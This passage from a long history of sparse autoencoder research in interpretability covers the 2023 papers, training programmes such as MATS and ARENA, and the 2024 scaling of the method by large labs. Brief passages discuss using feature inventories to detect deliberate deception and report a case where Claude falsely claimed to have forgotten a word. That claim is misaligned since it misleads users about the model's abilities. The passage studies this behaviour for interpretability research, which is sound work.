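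On average the latents scored far higher than individual entries of the residual stream, random directions or the output of two standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values fit a bell curve as poorly as possible. The advantage shrank with depth, and by layer 4 the SAE was roughly level with ICA. In the last layer it was barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late features may be hard to describe from the input alone because their main role is to affect the output. That is plausible, but it would mean that their measure could not show whether the SAEs worked in those layers. The scores were not evidence for superposition either, since they were also high for SAEs with fewer latents than the activation had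 entries.

A second experiment tested whether latents affect what the model does. The team used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on the same sentence with Vanessa in Bob's place and saved the values of the latents. They then copied these values, one latent at a time, into a run on the original sentence to make the model's predictions match those for the Vanessa sentence. This took fewer and smaller changes with SAE latents than with PCA directions. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity seemed to matter.

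To measure what the SAE lost, they also replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, which raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. (A perplexity of 25 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones.) In an appendix, they reported that when they varied the sparsity penalty, reconstruction got worse smoothly and no setting stood out. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

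### Bricken and colleagues, October 2023

Bricken and colleagues chose a much smaller model and studied it far more closely. Their transformer had one layer with 512 neurons, and they described it as in a sense the simplest language model that they profoundly didn't understand. Because it had only one layer, they could calculate almost directly how each latent changes the probabilities of the next token. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and focused on one with 4,096.

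One latent in this SAE responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded in the same way, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In a second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, the team found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first latent. The median correlation was 0.72 for all latents and 0.46 for neurons.

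An SAE trained on text containing Arabic might learn an Arabic latent even if the network doesn't use it. The team's best evidence that the network did use it came from the network's output, which plays no part in training the SAE. The Arabic latent raised the probability of Arabic characters, and setting it to zero made the network worse at predicting them. When the team held latents at a high value, the network generated text that matched the latents' descriptions.

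These examples were hand-picked, so the team also scored a wider sample. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated 162 latents and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which were which, looking at weak as well as strong activations. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even guess what the neuron stood for. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used descriptions of latents and neurons to predict which tokens each made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, against 50 per cent for guessing. The human result rests on one rater, but a gap that large is hard to explain by personal taste alone. Neurons were a weak baseline, though, because the theory of superposition predicts that they will be hard to interpret. The tests therefore showed that SAEs improved on neurons, but not how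 they compared with other methods.

The most persuasive result for the method may have involved base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, and the SAE with 4,096 had three. One of the three activated more strongly on letters and another on digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text, a pattern nobody would have thought to train a probe for.

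The same example shows a problem the team called feature splitting. A larger SAE adds new latents and also divides a smaller one's latents into finer ones. One of the larger SAEs had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal list of latents that a large enough SAE would reach, but they admitted that the "correct number of features" might not be a meaningful idea.

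To check how much of the layer the latents covered, they also replaced its real activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The network kept 79 per cent of the benefit that the layer normally brings to its predictions, or 94.5 per cent with one of the SAEs that had 131,072 latents. The team left 460 of the 4,096 latents out of its analysis because they were almost never active. Neel Nanda, who was not at Anthropic, published a replication on another one-layer model alongside the paper. Many latents were again interpretable, but more than half were rarely active, and nearly all of those detected the same direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

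Finally, the team shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the scrambled network, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done with saliency maps. Many of the SAE's latents responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a network more structure than the text alone would. This was a better control than most early work on saliency maps had, but the team compared the two networks by inspection. Heap and colleagues later used standard measures of SAE quality, including automated scores, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), and got broadly similar results for random and trained networks. High scores like those in both 2023 papers therefore do not by themselves show that an SAE has found something the network learnt.

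### What neither team tested

Neither paper showed that latents were useful for a task that anyone needed done. The Alice and Bob experiment came closest, but it measured how little researchers had to change to alter a model's answer, and it compared SAEs with PCA. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good set of features would let people monitor a network for a particular feature and change the network's behaviour, among other things, but they did not compare SAEs with existing ways of doing either, such as linear probes.

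The papers also did not show that the results would hold in large models. The biggest model in either had 410 million parameters, while GPT-3, already three years old, had 175 billion. Bricken and colleagues calculated that for a layer with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 latents per neuron would have a million latents. Its encoder and decoder would each need 10 billion weights, or 20 billion in total for one layer. Many features would also be so rare that the SAE might have to be trained on a large share of the model's own training text.

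The Anthropic team was nevertheless optimistic, writing that much of mechanistic interpretability now seemed to depend on a hard engineering and scaling problem, the kind leading AI companies are good at solving. This view may have attracted researchers as much as any of the measurements did, because it turned an open-ended scientific question into a programme with obvious next steps. People could work on larger SAEs, better penalties and more efficient training without first finding out whether the latents were useful. In a retrospective comment, Sharkey predicted that SAEs would probably be central to the field for the foreseeable future, but said they probably do not learn the features that matter most to how a network functions.

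### The hope of a complete inventory

The gamble was attractive because it might achieve a goal that probes could not reach even in principle. Suppose a company wants to know that its model will never deliberately deceive people. Testing can find examples of deception but cannot rule it out in situations nobody tried, and a probe may miss a kind of deception nobody has imagined. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that a complete list of a model's features would help with both problems, because researchers could check all of them for anything dangerous and have some basis for saying that it was absent.

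Cunningham and colleagues called this enumerative safety. They described it as an ambitious dream and hoped their work was a step towards it. It would require much more than readable latents. The list of features would have to be complete, since a missing feature might be the dangerous one. The descriptions would have to be right about weak and rare activations as well as strong ones. Researchers would also need to know how features combine, because a model could build a harmful plan out of harmless concepts.

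The 2023 evidence was weakest on completeness. In a layer with only 512 neurons, 131,072 latents still left 5.5 per cent of the layer's benefit unexplained, and Bricken and colleagues expected each further gain to need more latents than the last. A feature for some rare form of deception could easily be missing, since its absence would hardly affect the average. Feature splitting also made it unclear whether a final list of features existed. An incomplete SAE might still have been very useful, for instance by bringing unexpected concepts to researchers' attention, but it could not have supported a guarantee. By March 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it clear that SAEs in their current form were far from capturing a definitive set of a model's concepts, and they doubted that such a set existed.

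## How mentorship programmes, tutorials and shared tools drew in newcomers

In late 2023 a newcomer could train a respectable SAE in a day, although a complete inventory of a model's concepts was still a distant goal. Mechanistic interpretability already attracted many people looking for a first project in AI safety, because experiments on small models need little computing power and give quick results, and this was also true of SAEs. Within about a year of the two 2023 papers, newcomers also had an SAE course, free software, a website for browsing latents, published lists of project ideas and supervisors already working on SAEs. A beginner with no strong views about methods could easily end up with an SAE project.

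### An SAE for about ten dollars

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), a forum post, describes the time and money needed to train SAEs on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers had already studied at length. Joseph Bloom was then a scholar at MATS, the mentorship programme that had also supported Hoagy Cunningham. He first trained an SAE with 50,000 latents, which took 20 hours and perhaps $10 of computing. Days later, using advice from Anthropic and other researchers, he trained an SAE with half as many latents in three hours. He published 12 of these smaller SAEs, covering every layer. When he replaced the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's loss rose from 3.3 to at most 3.57.

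Bloom had credited the speed-up partly to a trick for reviving latents that never activate, but a reader soon found a bug that kept it from working properly. The SAEs had few such latents anyway, because Bloom had also made them smaller, and he still judged them quite good. A method that can work despite such bugs suits beginners, but it also makes their mistakes harder to notice.

Bloom suggested three small projects for readers who wanted to try SAEs before committing to them: finding latents that tend to activate together, finding latents in neighbouring layers that track the same thing, and finding latents whose most striking examples are misleading. A beginner could do much of this with the published SAEs, without training a new one. None of the projects involved checking whether an SAE does a job better than a simpler tool. Bloom admitted that the field lacked good measures of SAE quality,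 but he also called SAEs a major scientific breakthrough and compared them to DNA sequencing, which probably left newcomers more excited than doubtful.

### A course, a library and a website

Newcomers who needed more guidance could use *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, by Callum McDougall. He wrote the exercises for ARENA, a course that trains people for technical AI safety work, and was already revising them on 20 December 2023, eleven weeks after Anthropic's paper. After talking to Neel Nanda and others at MATS, he put them online for people outside the course. They run in a web browser and come with solutions. In the much longer version of October 2024, readers load ready-made SAEs, rebuild the displays researchers use to inspect latents, work out how latents affect one another and train their own SAEs.

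ARENA had 11 participants in early 2024 and 33 that September, when about 350 people applied. One of its five weeks covered interpretability, and participants guessed that learning that material on their own would have taken them 3.7 weeks. SAEs were only part of that week, which also covered linear probes, the main alternative. The same iteration added a week on evaluating language models.

According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, an interpretability topic should be an active area of research. The course had no exercises on causal tracing, an influential older technique, partly because few people were still working on it. This rule is sensible for a course that prepares people to do research, but it also creates a feedback loop. A popular method gets a place on the course, which then trains more people to use it, so the number of people using it can grow even if nobody misjudges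 the method.

Bloom published his training code along with his SAEs and later wrote *SAELens* (2024), a free software library that he maintained with David Chanin. The library includes tutorials and lets users download SAEs for various models, train new ones and display the results. Nanda had also released training code, which others used to train SAEs on GPT-2 Small.

The website Neuronpedia required even less skill. It began as a game in which visitors explained what individual neurons respond to. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, players contributed more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, under Bloom's direction, the site dropped the game to focus on serving researchers. When it relaunched, it had pages for more than 600,000 SAE latents. Each page showed text that activated the latent, and visitors could test the latent on their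 own text. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, had paid for a year of development.

These channels also directed newcomers to one another, so someone who entered through one would soon come across the others. Neuronpedia advised people who wanted to work on SAEs to apply to ARENA or MATS, and the longer ARENA exercises introduced students to SAELens and Neuronpedia.

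Shared tools made SAEs easier to test as well as to use. When asked what would happen if SAEs turned out to be bad, Neuronpedia's founders said they were cautiously optimistic and hoped the site would help people find out quickly, perhaps by comparing SAEs with other techniques. Some of the same people later worked on evaluation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues created SAEBench, a set of eight measures of SAE performance, because most earlier work had relied on proxy metrics of unclear practical relevance. Their coauthors included Bloom, Chanin, McDougall, Nanda and Neuronpedia's developer, Johnny Lin. By 2026, Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also described free tools for studying ordinary neurons, attention heads and other parts of a model, so some of the work put into the site remained useful after enthusiasm for SAEs declined.

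### Neel Nanda's training phase

The last thing a newcomer needed was a supervisor. MATS paid for scholars to spend ten weeks in Berkeley working with a senior researcher, and many stayed on for a longer extension. In the winter of 2023–24 it accepted 63 of 429 applicants, gave them housing and office space, and arranged grants of $4,800 a month. Nanda, who worked at DeepMind, took ten of the 63, far more than most mentors. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, describe how he chose them:

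1. Applicants spent about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and showed him what progress they had made.
2. He admitted 30 of them to a month of online training, which began on 20 November 2023, less than seven weeks after Anthropic's paper.
3. They watched him do research, heard lectures on core techniques and SAEs, and discussed papers that included *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*.
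4. They then worked in pairs on a short research project, and Nanda picked ten people mainly on the strength of these projects.
5. The successful pairs continued the same projects in Berkeley from January.

A scholar therefore arrived in Berkeley with a topic, a partner and some early results. Nanda did not have to tell anyone to work on SAEs for this process to favour them. Trainees had two weeks to impress him, and he had just taught them a new method with many unanswered questions. (Other mentors were sometimes more direct. In the previous summer's cohort, about a quarter of scholars had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list.)

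Career pressure also favoured SAE projects. At the end of the winter programme, more than 60 per cent of scholars considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in AI safety. Of the 42 who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue, 30 got it. An SAE project was a fairly safe way to have something to show after ten weeks, because the code, data and supervisor were already in place.

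Nanda also taught his trainees to question the field, and one discussion session was called "Is Mech Interp Useful?" In *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a workshop talk he gave that December, he set out to assess the evidence for SAEs and their biggest problems. He later coauthored the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues, which also came out of a MATS project. The 2026 papers that ML Anthology lists under his name are mostly about other topics, such as how language models reason and plan. Newcomers who followed a mentor like Nanda into SAEs may have copied his choice of method, but they also learnt from someone prepared to abandon it.

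### From scholar to mentor

Joseph Bloom went from scholar to supervisor within a year. According to MATS, he trained under Nanda in the winter 2023–24 cohort, wrote SAELens and now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 2024 he supervised an SAE project at LASR Labs, another programme, in London. His team studied absorption, a fault in which, for example, a latent for words starting with S fails to respond to *short*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) presented the results in September, eight months after Bloom started his research phase in Berkeley.

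David Chanin, the first author, joined Bloom in maintaining SAELens and became a MATS fellow himself. He and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had been a MATS mentor in Bloom's cohort, then produced a toolkit for testing SAEs on artificial data. Nanda had supervised Bloom, who in turn supervised Chanin, and each of them produced tools or research that made SAEs easier for the next person to study.

The absorption team wrote in a summary of *A is for Absorption* that the importance of their work "rests in part on the surrounding hype". A fault does matter more in a tool that hundreds of people use than in one nobody has heard of. A popular method can therefore attract critics as well as imitators, and both count as people working on SAEs.

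Bloom's case is atypical. He had worked as a data scientist before he joined MATS and had also maintained TransformerLens, a widely used library for examining language models. MATS features him on its home page because his career went well. His path shows how quickly a student in this system could become a teacher, but it is little evidence of how many people did.

### How much of MATS was interpretability

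MATS published figures for several cohorts, but it did not measure the same thing each time.

| Cohort | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects involving mechanistic interpretability | About 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Talks featuring mechanistic interpretability | 37% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Presentations featuring any interpretability | 52% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Scholar research on interpretability | 44% |
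| Summer 2024 | Planned scholar research on interpretability | 35% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Scholars with an interpretability mentor | 23% |

The three figures for winter 2023–24 describe the same 63 people but vary with the definition used. A talk could feature interpretability without having it as its main subject, which would explain why 52 per cent is higher than 44. The closest comparison between cohorts is for mechanistic interpretability, which rose from about 20 per cent of projects in summer 2023 to 37 per cent of talks the following winter. Even if the two measures differ somewhat, the share seems to have grown a lot in the months when the first SAE papers appeared. Nanda's decision to take ten scholars explains part of the growth. If all ten were among the roughly 28 people who made up the 44 per cent, he supervised more than a third of the interpretability work.

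None of these percentages is a share for SAEs. Interpretability at MATS included steering, the study of how networks change during training, and much else. A rough lower bound for SAEs comes from publications. MATS puts the paper by Cunningham and colleagues at the top of its research page, and its website credits fellows or alumni with at least seven other SAE papers:

- Four are about measuring SAE quality. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used board games. SAEBench is another. In a separate paper, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues measured how well people or language models could use SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on irrelevant cues. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in *SynthSAEBench*, used artificial data.
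- Two propose new designs. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes nested inside one another, to reduce splitting and absorption. Mudide, Engels and colleagues cut the cost of training by sending each activation to one of several smaller SAEs.
- The last is the critical study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

Eight papers is a small part of the more than 200 that MATS researchers have produced since late 2021, but eight must be an undercount because it leaves out forum posts such as Bloom's. MATS found in a survey of 72 early alumni that posts on the forum LessWrong were the most common type of publication. The eight papers also come from a small group of researchers. Adam Karvonen and Nanda each coauthored four, including three they wrote together.

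*Sparse Coding*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents work on SAEs and related methods. The entry lists the DeepMind post among its critiques, so the estimate dates from after March 2025 and may not hold for early 2024. If the field was about that size then, a mentor with ten scholars a season could noticeably increase it.

### MATS tries to rebalance

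MATS saw early that it might unintentionally steer the whole field if it supported too many mentors with the same style of research. Rocket and colleagues estimated that about 500 people worldwide were doing technical AI safety research, while a single MATS cohort had about 60. They concluded that the winter cohort had contained too much mechanistic interpretability and planned to shift places towards evaluations, oversight and control, which means preventing harm from a model even if it is untrustworthy. The target for interpretability in summer 2024 was 35 per cent of scholar research, down from 44. By a rough count, the number of interpretability mentors still rose, from about 8 of 23 in the winter to 11 of 39 in the summer, but their share fell.

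MATS also asked outside experts to help choose mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 scholars, while the programme expected to take 80. MATS calls its solution a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, advisers help choose mentors, mentors choose scholars, and scholars often choose their own projects. Twelve advisers rated the mentor applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7, and picked some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied.

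MATS's acceptance rates do not suggest that its advisers favoured people like themselves. Six of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability, including Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who had helped start the work on SAEs. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, but they mostly rated applicants in their own areas. MATS still accepted only 7 of the 24 interpretability applicants (29 per cent), the lowest rate of the five research areas, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. Interpretability ended up with 18 per cent of the mentors and 23 per cent of the scholars.

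A subtler problem is that most decisions in the chain are about people, not projects. The experts who approved a well-known SAE researcher as a mentor may have thought only that the mentor was good, and left the choice of method to the mentor and the student. A student who gets a place with that mentor may still reasonably infer that several experts think SAEs are worth studying. Some readers also complained that MATS had published too little about its advisers for outsiders to judge the process. MATS replied that anonymity made ratings franker, though it later named ten of the twelve advisers.

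The fall from 44 to 23 per cent came before DeepMind's announcement of March 2025. MATS had announced in spring 2024, well before the main negative results, that it planned to cut back. The reason it gave was the balance of its portfolio, not the failure of any method. Some of the decline in newcomers' interpretability work was therefore not caused by researchers following DeepMind's example.

### Did the programmes create the interest?

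MATS may simply have given people what they already wanted. When it set its target for summer 2024, interpretability was still the most popular subject among both applicants and prospective mentors. MATS had also had little choice of mentors. In summer 2023 it turned down only about two of the people who offered to mentor, and of the seven governance researchers it approached, only one was interested. At ARENA's sixth iteration, in 2025, eight participants thought the course was too short, and a main reason was that they wanted two weeks on interpretability instead of one.

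People apply to programmes that offer what they want to do, so someone who hoped to work on AI policy would have had little reason to apply to MATS in 2023. A commenter on the winter retrospective argued that the interests of a MATS cohort were shaped by the programme and its selection process, and pointed to ERA, another fellowship, which was giving two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. The same commenter suspected that scholars' career ambitions both influenced their research interests and followed from them. The three organisations that scholars most wanted to meet at the career fair, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, all had interpretability teams, so some scholars may have chosen the research because they wanted to join those companies.

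Scholars' accounts suggest that MATS increased the total amount of research as well as steering it. When Rocket and colleagues asked scholars what they would have done that winter without the programme, 24 per cent said independent alignment research, 13 per cent research with another mentor and 21 per cent a job at a technology company outside the field. In the survey of earlier alumni, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication would possibly or probably not have existed without MATS. People may overstate the influence of a programme they enjoyed, and fewer than half of the alumni replied. Even with a large allowance for both problems, a fair number of papers would not have been written without MATS.

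However, all the evidence about demand concerns interpretability in general. Newcomers were interested in the field before SAEs became popular, and the programmes probably channelled that interest more than they created it. Applicants in November 2023 are much less likely to have had a settled preference for SAEs, which most of the field had heard of only weeks earlier. A lecture from Nanda, a set of finished exercises and a free library could have made a real difference to their choice of method.

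## The laboratories scale the method, 2024

Newcomers trained their SAEs on small models such as GPT-2 Small. In early 2024 it was still unclear whether the method would work on a model the public used, and only the large companies could find out. Between May and August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported on SAEs trained on much larger models. They showed that the method scaled, but none checked whether a well-trained linear probe or a good prompt could do the same jobs.

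### Claude and the Golden Gate Bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The 26 authors included Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the first paper of autumn 2023, and Callum McDougall, who had written the ARENA exercises. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65 per cent of the latents were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working ones.

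These latents were far more abstract than those from the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Russian, Greek, Japanese and other languages, and also in photographs, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. Another responded to mistakes in computer code, including the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages and a division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team held this latent at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they forced it far below zero, the model responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the fault. The second result is hard to explain unless the latent corresponds to something the model uses.

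In the most interesting case for safety, Claude was asked to forget a word and claimed that it had, which is impossible for a model of this kind. Templeton and colleagues noticed that a latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When they held it at twice its maximum activation, the model repeated the word and explained that it could not forget. They used the example to argue for methods that need no labels, since a researcher building a probe for deception might never have thought to look for inner conflict. They also found latents for power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons, but warned readers not to infer much from these, because a model trained on text about lies will represent lying. They said outright that they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety.

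Their main comparison was again with neurons. For 82 per cent of the latents they sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, and random latents were easier to interpret than random neurons. In a few cases they also built probes from the handful of examples they had used to find a latent, subtracting the activations for the negative examples from those for the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most were useless for steering. But probes are weakest with so few examples, and the team said that the result might not hold with more data. The paper did not establish whether an SAE or a probe would be the better choice with a few hundred labelled examples.

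The paper also reported evidence that even the largest SAE was incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in that SAE. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training text. Concepts usually had one if their frequency was above a threshold slightly below one occurrence per N words, where N is the number of working latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion words would therefore need an SAE with roughly a billion working latents. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that doing so with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

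Two days after the paper, Anthropic put a version of the model online for the public for 24 hours with the bridge latent turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would suggest paying the bridge toll. Willison, in a 24 May blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, called the model "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

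Anthropic stressed that nobody had told the model to pretend or trained it on extra data, and described the method as a precise, surgical change to its activations. The change itself was precise, but its effects were broad enough that the model brought up the bridge when asked about pelicans. The demonstration also didn't show that SAEs were a good way to steer. A user could have got much the same behaviour by asking Claude to mention the bridge in every answer, and Anthropic published no comparison of the two.

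### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

OpenAI followed on 6 June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They had largely solved the problem of dead latents, which no longer activate, and only 7 per cent of the total were dead. They achieved this mainly through two changes. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added a second, smaller loss that trains dead latents to reproduce whatever the live ones have missed.

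Gao and colleagues also judged what a reconstruction loses more strictly than their predecessors had. The usual score compares the damage done by inserting the SAE with the damage done by setting the activations to zero. On that score, their SAE preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well. They therefore estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 did with the SAE inserted, and found that it was 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), added that a full map of such a model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents, and that many of the latents already found were still hard to interpret.

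Gao and colleagues also went further than Anthropic in testing the latents. For 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a language or the sentiment of a review, they measured how well the best single latent could predict the answer. It did better than the best single entry of the residual stream, but they did not compare it with a normal linear probe, which combines all the entries. In GPT-2 Small they also deleted latents one at a time to measure how widely this affected the model's next-token predictions. Deleting a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14 per cent of the possible predictions, compared with 60 per cent for a single entry of the residual stream. Latents therefore had more specific effects than raw entries, but raw entries were a weak baseline, as neurons had been in 2023.

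### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind had committed to SAEs before the bridge demonstration. In a progress update earlier that year, its interpretability team named its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team also reported that it had failed to find an artificial model simple enough to provide an answer key, because one candidate was too hard to build and another was too simple to resemble a language model. The steering directions it built from SAE latents only sometimes worked better than the originals.

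In August 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models. Training them took over 20 per cent as much computing power as training GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations. By one estimate, that much computing power would cost an outsider more than $200,000. Anthropic had kept its SAEs private, and OpenAI had released SAEs only for GPT-2 Small, along with a viewer for the GPT-4 latents. Gemma Scope gave outsiders SAEs for every layer of models that were good enough for realistic tasks.

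Gemma Scope was a set of tools that let other people test whether SAEs were better than other methods, a question it did not settle itself. Several of the critical tests of the following year relied on it. A large laboratory's investment therefore drew more users to SAEs and also helped produce much of the evidence against them.

### One defect after another

In 2024 researchers worked through the known faults of the basic SAE, starting with shrinkage. In the earlier example with three colours, the red latent should have been 1 but came out at 0.9 because the encoder had an offset of −0.1. An SAE can use such an offset to remove weak interference. Suppose the overlap between directions gives green a false reading of 0.08. Adding −0.1 and applying the ReLU sets it to zero, but the same step takes 0.1 off the true reading for red. The sparsity penalty also pushes true readings down.

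In April 2024 Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the Gated SAE, which separates two steps that the ReLU had combined. One calculation determines which latents are on and another determines how strongly, so red can pass the first test and still have a value of 1.

Gao and colleagues' TopK design replaced the penalty with Makhzani and Frey's 2013 rule of keeping only the k largest latents. With k = 1, red stays at 1 and the false green disappears. Researchers could also set the number of active latents directly, instead of guessing a value of λ and waiting to see how many it left active. To test whether shrinkage mattered, the team took trained SAEs, kept each one's choice of active latents and searched for values that would rebuild the activations better. The new values were higher on average than the originals in the ReLU SAEs but not in the TopK SAEs. The correction closed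 only part of the gap between the designs, so TopK had improved something besides shrinkage.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that TopK gives every token exactly k latents, although some tokens carry more information than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's BatchTopK instead keeps an average of k latents per token across a batch. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with activations of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and the other with 0.9 and 0.05. TopK keeps two for each token, so it drops the 0.8 but keeps the 0.05. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which gives the first token three latents and the second token one.

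JumpReLU, which DeepMind used for Gemma Scope, gets similar flexibility by giving each latent its own threshold. A reading below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. With a threshold of 0.1, the false green of 0.08 disappears and red stays at 1. The thresholds are hard to train because a slight change to one usually leaves the output exactly as it was. The standard training method therefore gets no signal about which way to move the threshold, and researchers have to use an approximation. The function had already appeared in a 2019 paper on defending networks against malicious inputs.

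Unlike these designs, the Matryoshka SAE, by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, was aimed at absorption, the fault that stops an S latent from activating on *short*. It is named after Russian nesting dolls because it arranges the latents in nested groups. Each group, from the smallest to the full list, must rebuild the activation as well as it can on its own. General latents tend to end up in the smallest group because they are useful most often.

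A small calculation shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the activation for *short* is the S direction plus a direction for the word itself, each of length one and at right angles, and only the S latent is in the first group. If the S latent is active, the first group's reconstruction lacks only the word's own direction, and the squared error is 1. If absorption leaves the S latent inactive, the reconstruction lacks both directions, and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss, while with the earlier λ of 0.2 it would reduce the sparsity penalty by only about 0.12. The actual design limits the number of active latents instead of penalising them, but it discourages absorption for the same reason. Absorption can still happen between latents in the same group.

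### A score that anyone could improve

Researchers justified most of these designs with the same kind of plot. The horizontal axis shows the average number of latents active per token, and the vertical axis shows either the reconstruction error or the damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. Researchers train each design at several levels of sparsity, and each resulting SAE is one point on that design's curve. A lower curve means better reconstruction for the same number of active latents. Google DeepMind described its forthcoming design in the progress update as a "moderate Pareto-improvement", meaning it did better on one axis without doing worse on the other.

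Improving SAE design was close to an ideal research project for a newcomer, because each published curve gave the next person a target to beat. A researcher could replace the activation function, change the penalty or borrow a technique from 2013, and find out within days whether the curve had improved. Reviewers could then compare the result with other people's numbers. These incentives alone could explain many papers on SAE design, without much herding in the strict sense.

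An SAE with the best possible score on the plot would reveal nothing about how the model works. Gao and colleagues describe an SAE with unlimited latents that activates exactly one of them for each input. It could assign a separate latent to every activation it might meet, so it would be as sparse as possible and reconstruct everything perfectly. Real SAEs are nowhere near this extreme, but the plot can mislead in ordinary cases too. Absorption, for instance, reduces the number of active latents without harming the reconstruction, so an SAE with this fault scores better.

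Researchers at the large laboratories knew that better proxy metrics did not guarantee more interpretable latents. Templeton and colleagues had tried an alternative penalty that improved their metrics but made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons they could not work out. Gao and colleagues wrote that a better tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity was not the final goal, so they built other measures. The tradeoff was a reasonable guide in their tests, since TopK SAEs also beat ReLU SAEs at detecting known concepts and were easier to describe with simple text patterns. But when they let more latents be active, reconstruction kept improving while the score for detecting known concepts rose and then fell.

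In SAEBench, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues later compared more than 200 SAEs of different designs on tasks such as detecting a concept with a few latents, removing unwanted knowledge from a model and avoiding absorption. They found that gains on the usual proxy metrics did not reliably carry over to these tasks. Matryoshka SAEs were the clearest example, doing slightly worse than other designs on those metrics but much better at keeping concepts apart.

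Zach Furman had blamed interpretability's repeated false starts on the lack of a public score. SAE research had one in 2024, and it probably made the problem worse. Researchers could make steady, measurable progress on reconstruction without advancing the question of usefulness beyond where Bricken and colleagues had left it in October 2023. The plot compared SAEs only with other SAEs. It could not include a linear probe, which does not reconstruct anything, so progress on the plot could not have shown researchers that a simpler tool performed better.

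### The objections of 2024

On 5 May, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve, and he scored them in *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day the paper appeared. By his count it achieved the first three, which were the only ones he had thought more likely than not. The seven it did not achieve included matching existing methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour. Casper called the paper a disappointment and gave it a score of −0.74, which is the number of achievements (3) minus the sum of the probabilities he had assigned (3.74). The results were therefore only slightly below his expectations, and his main complaint was about how Anthropic presented them.

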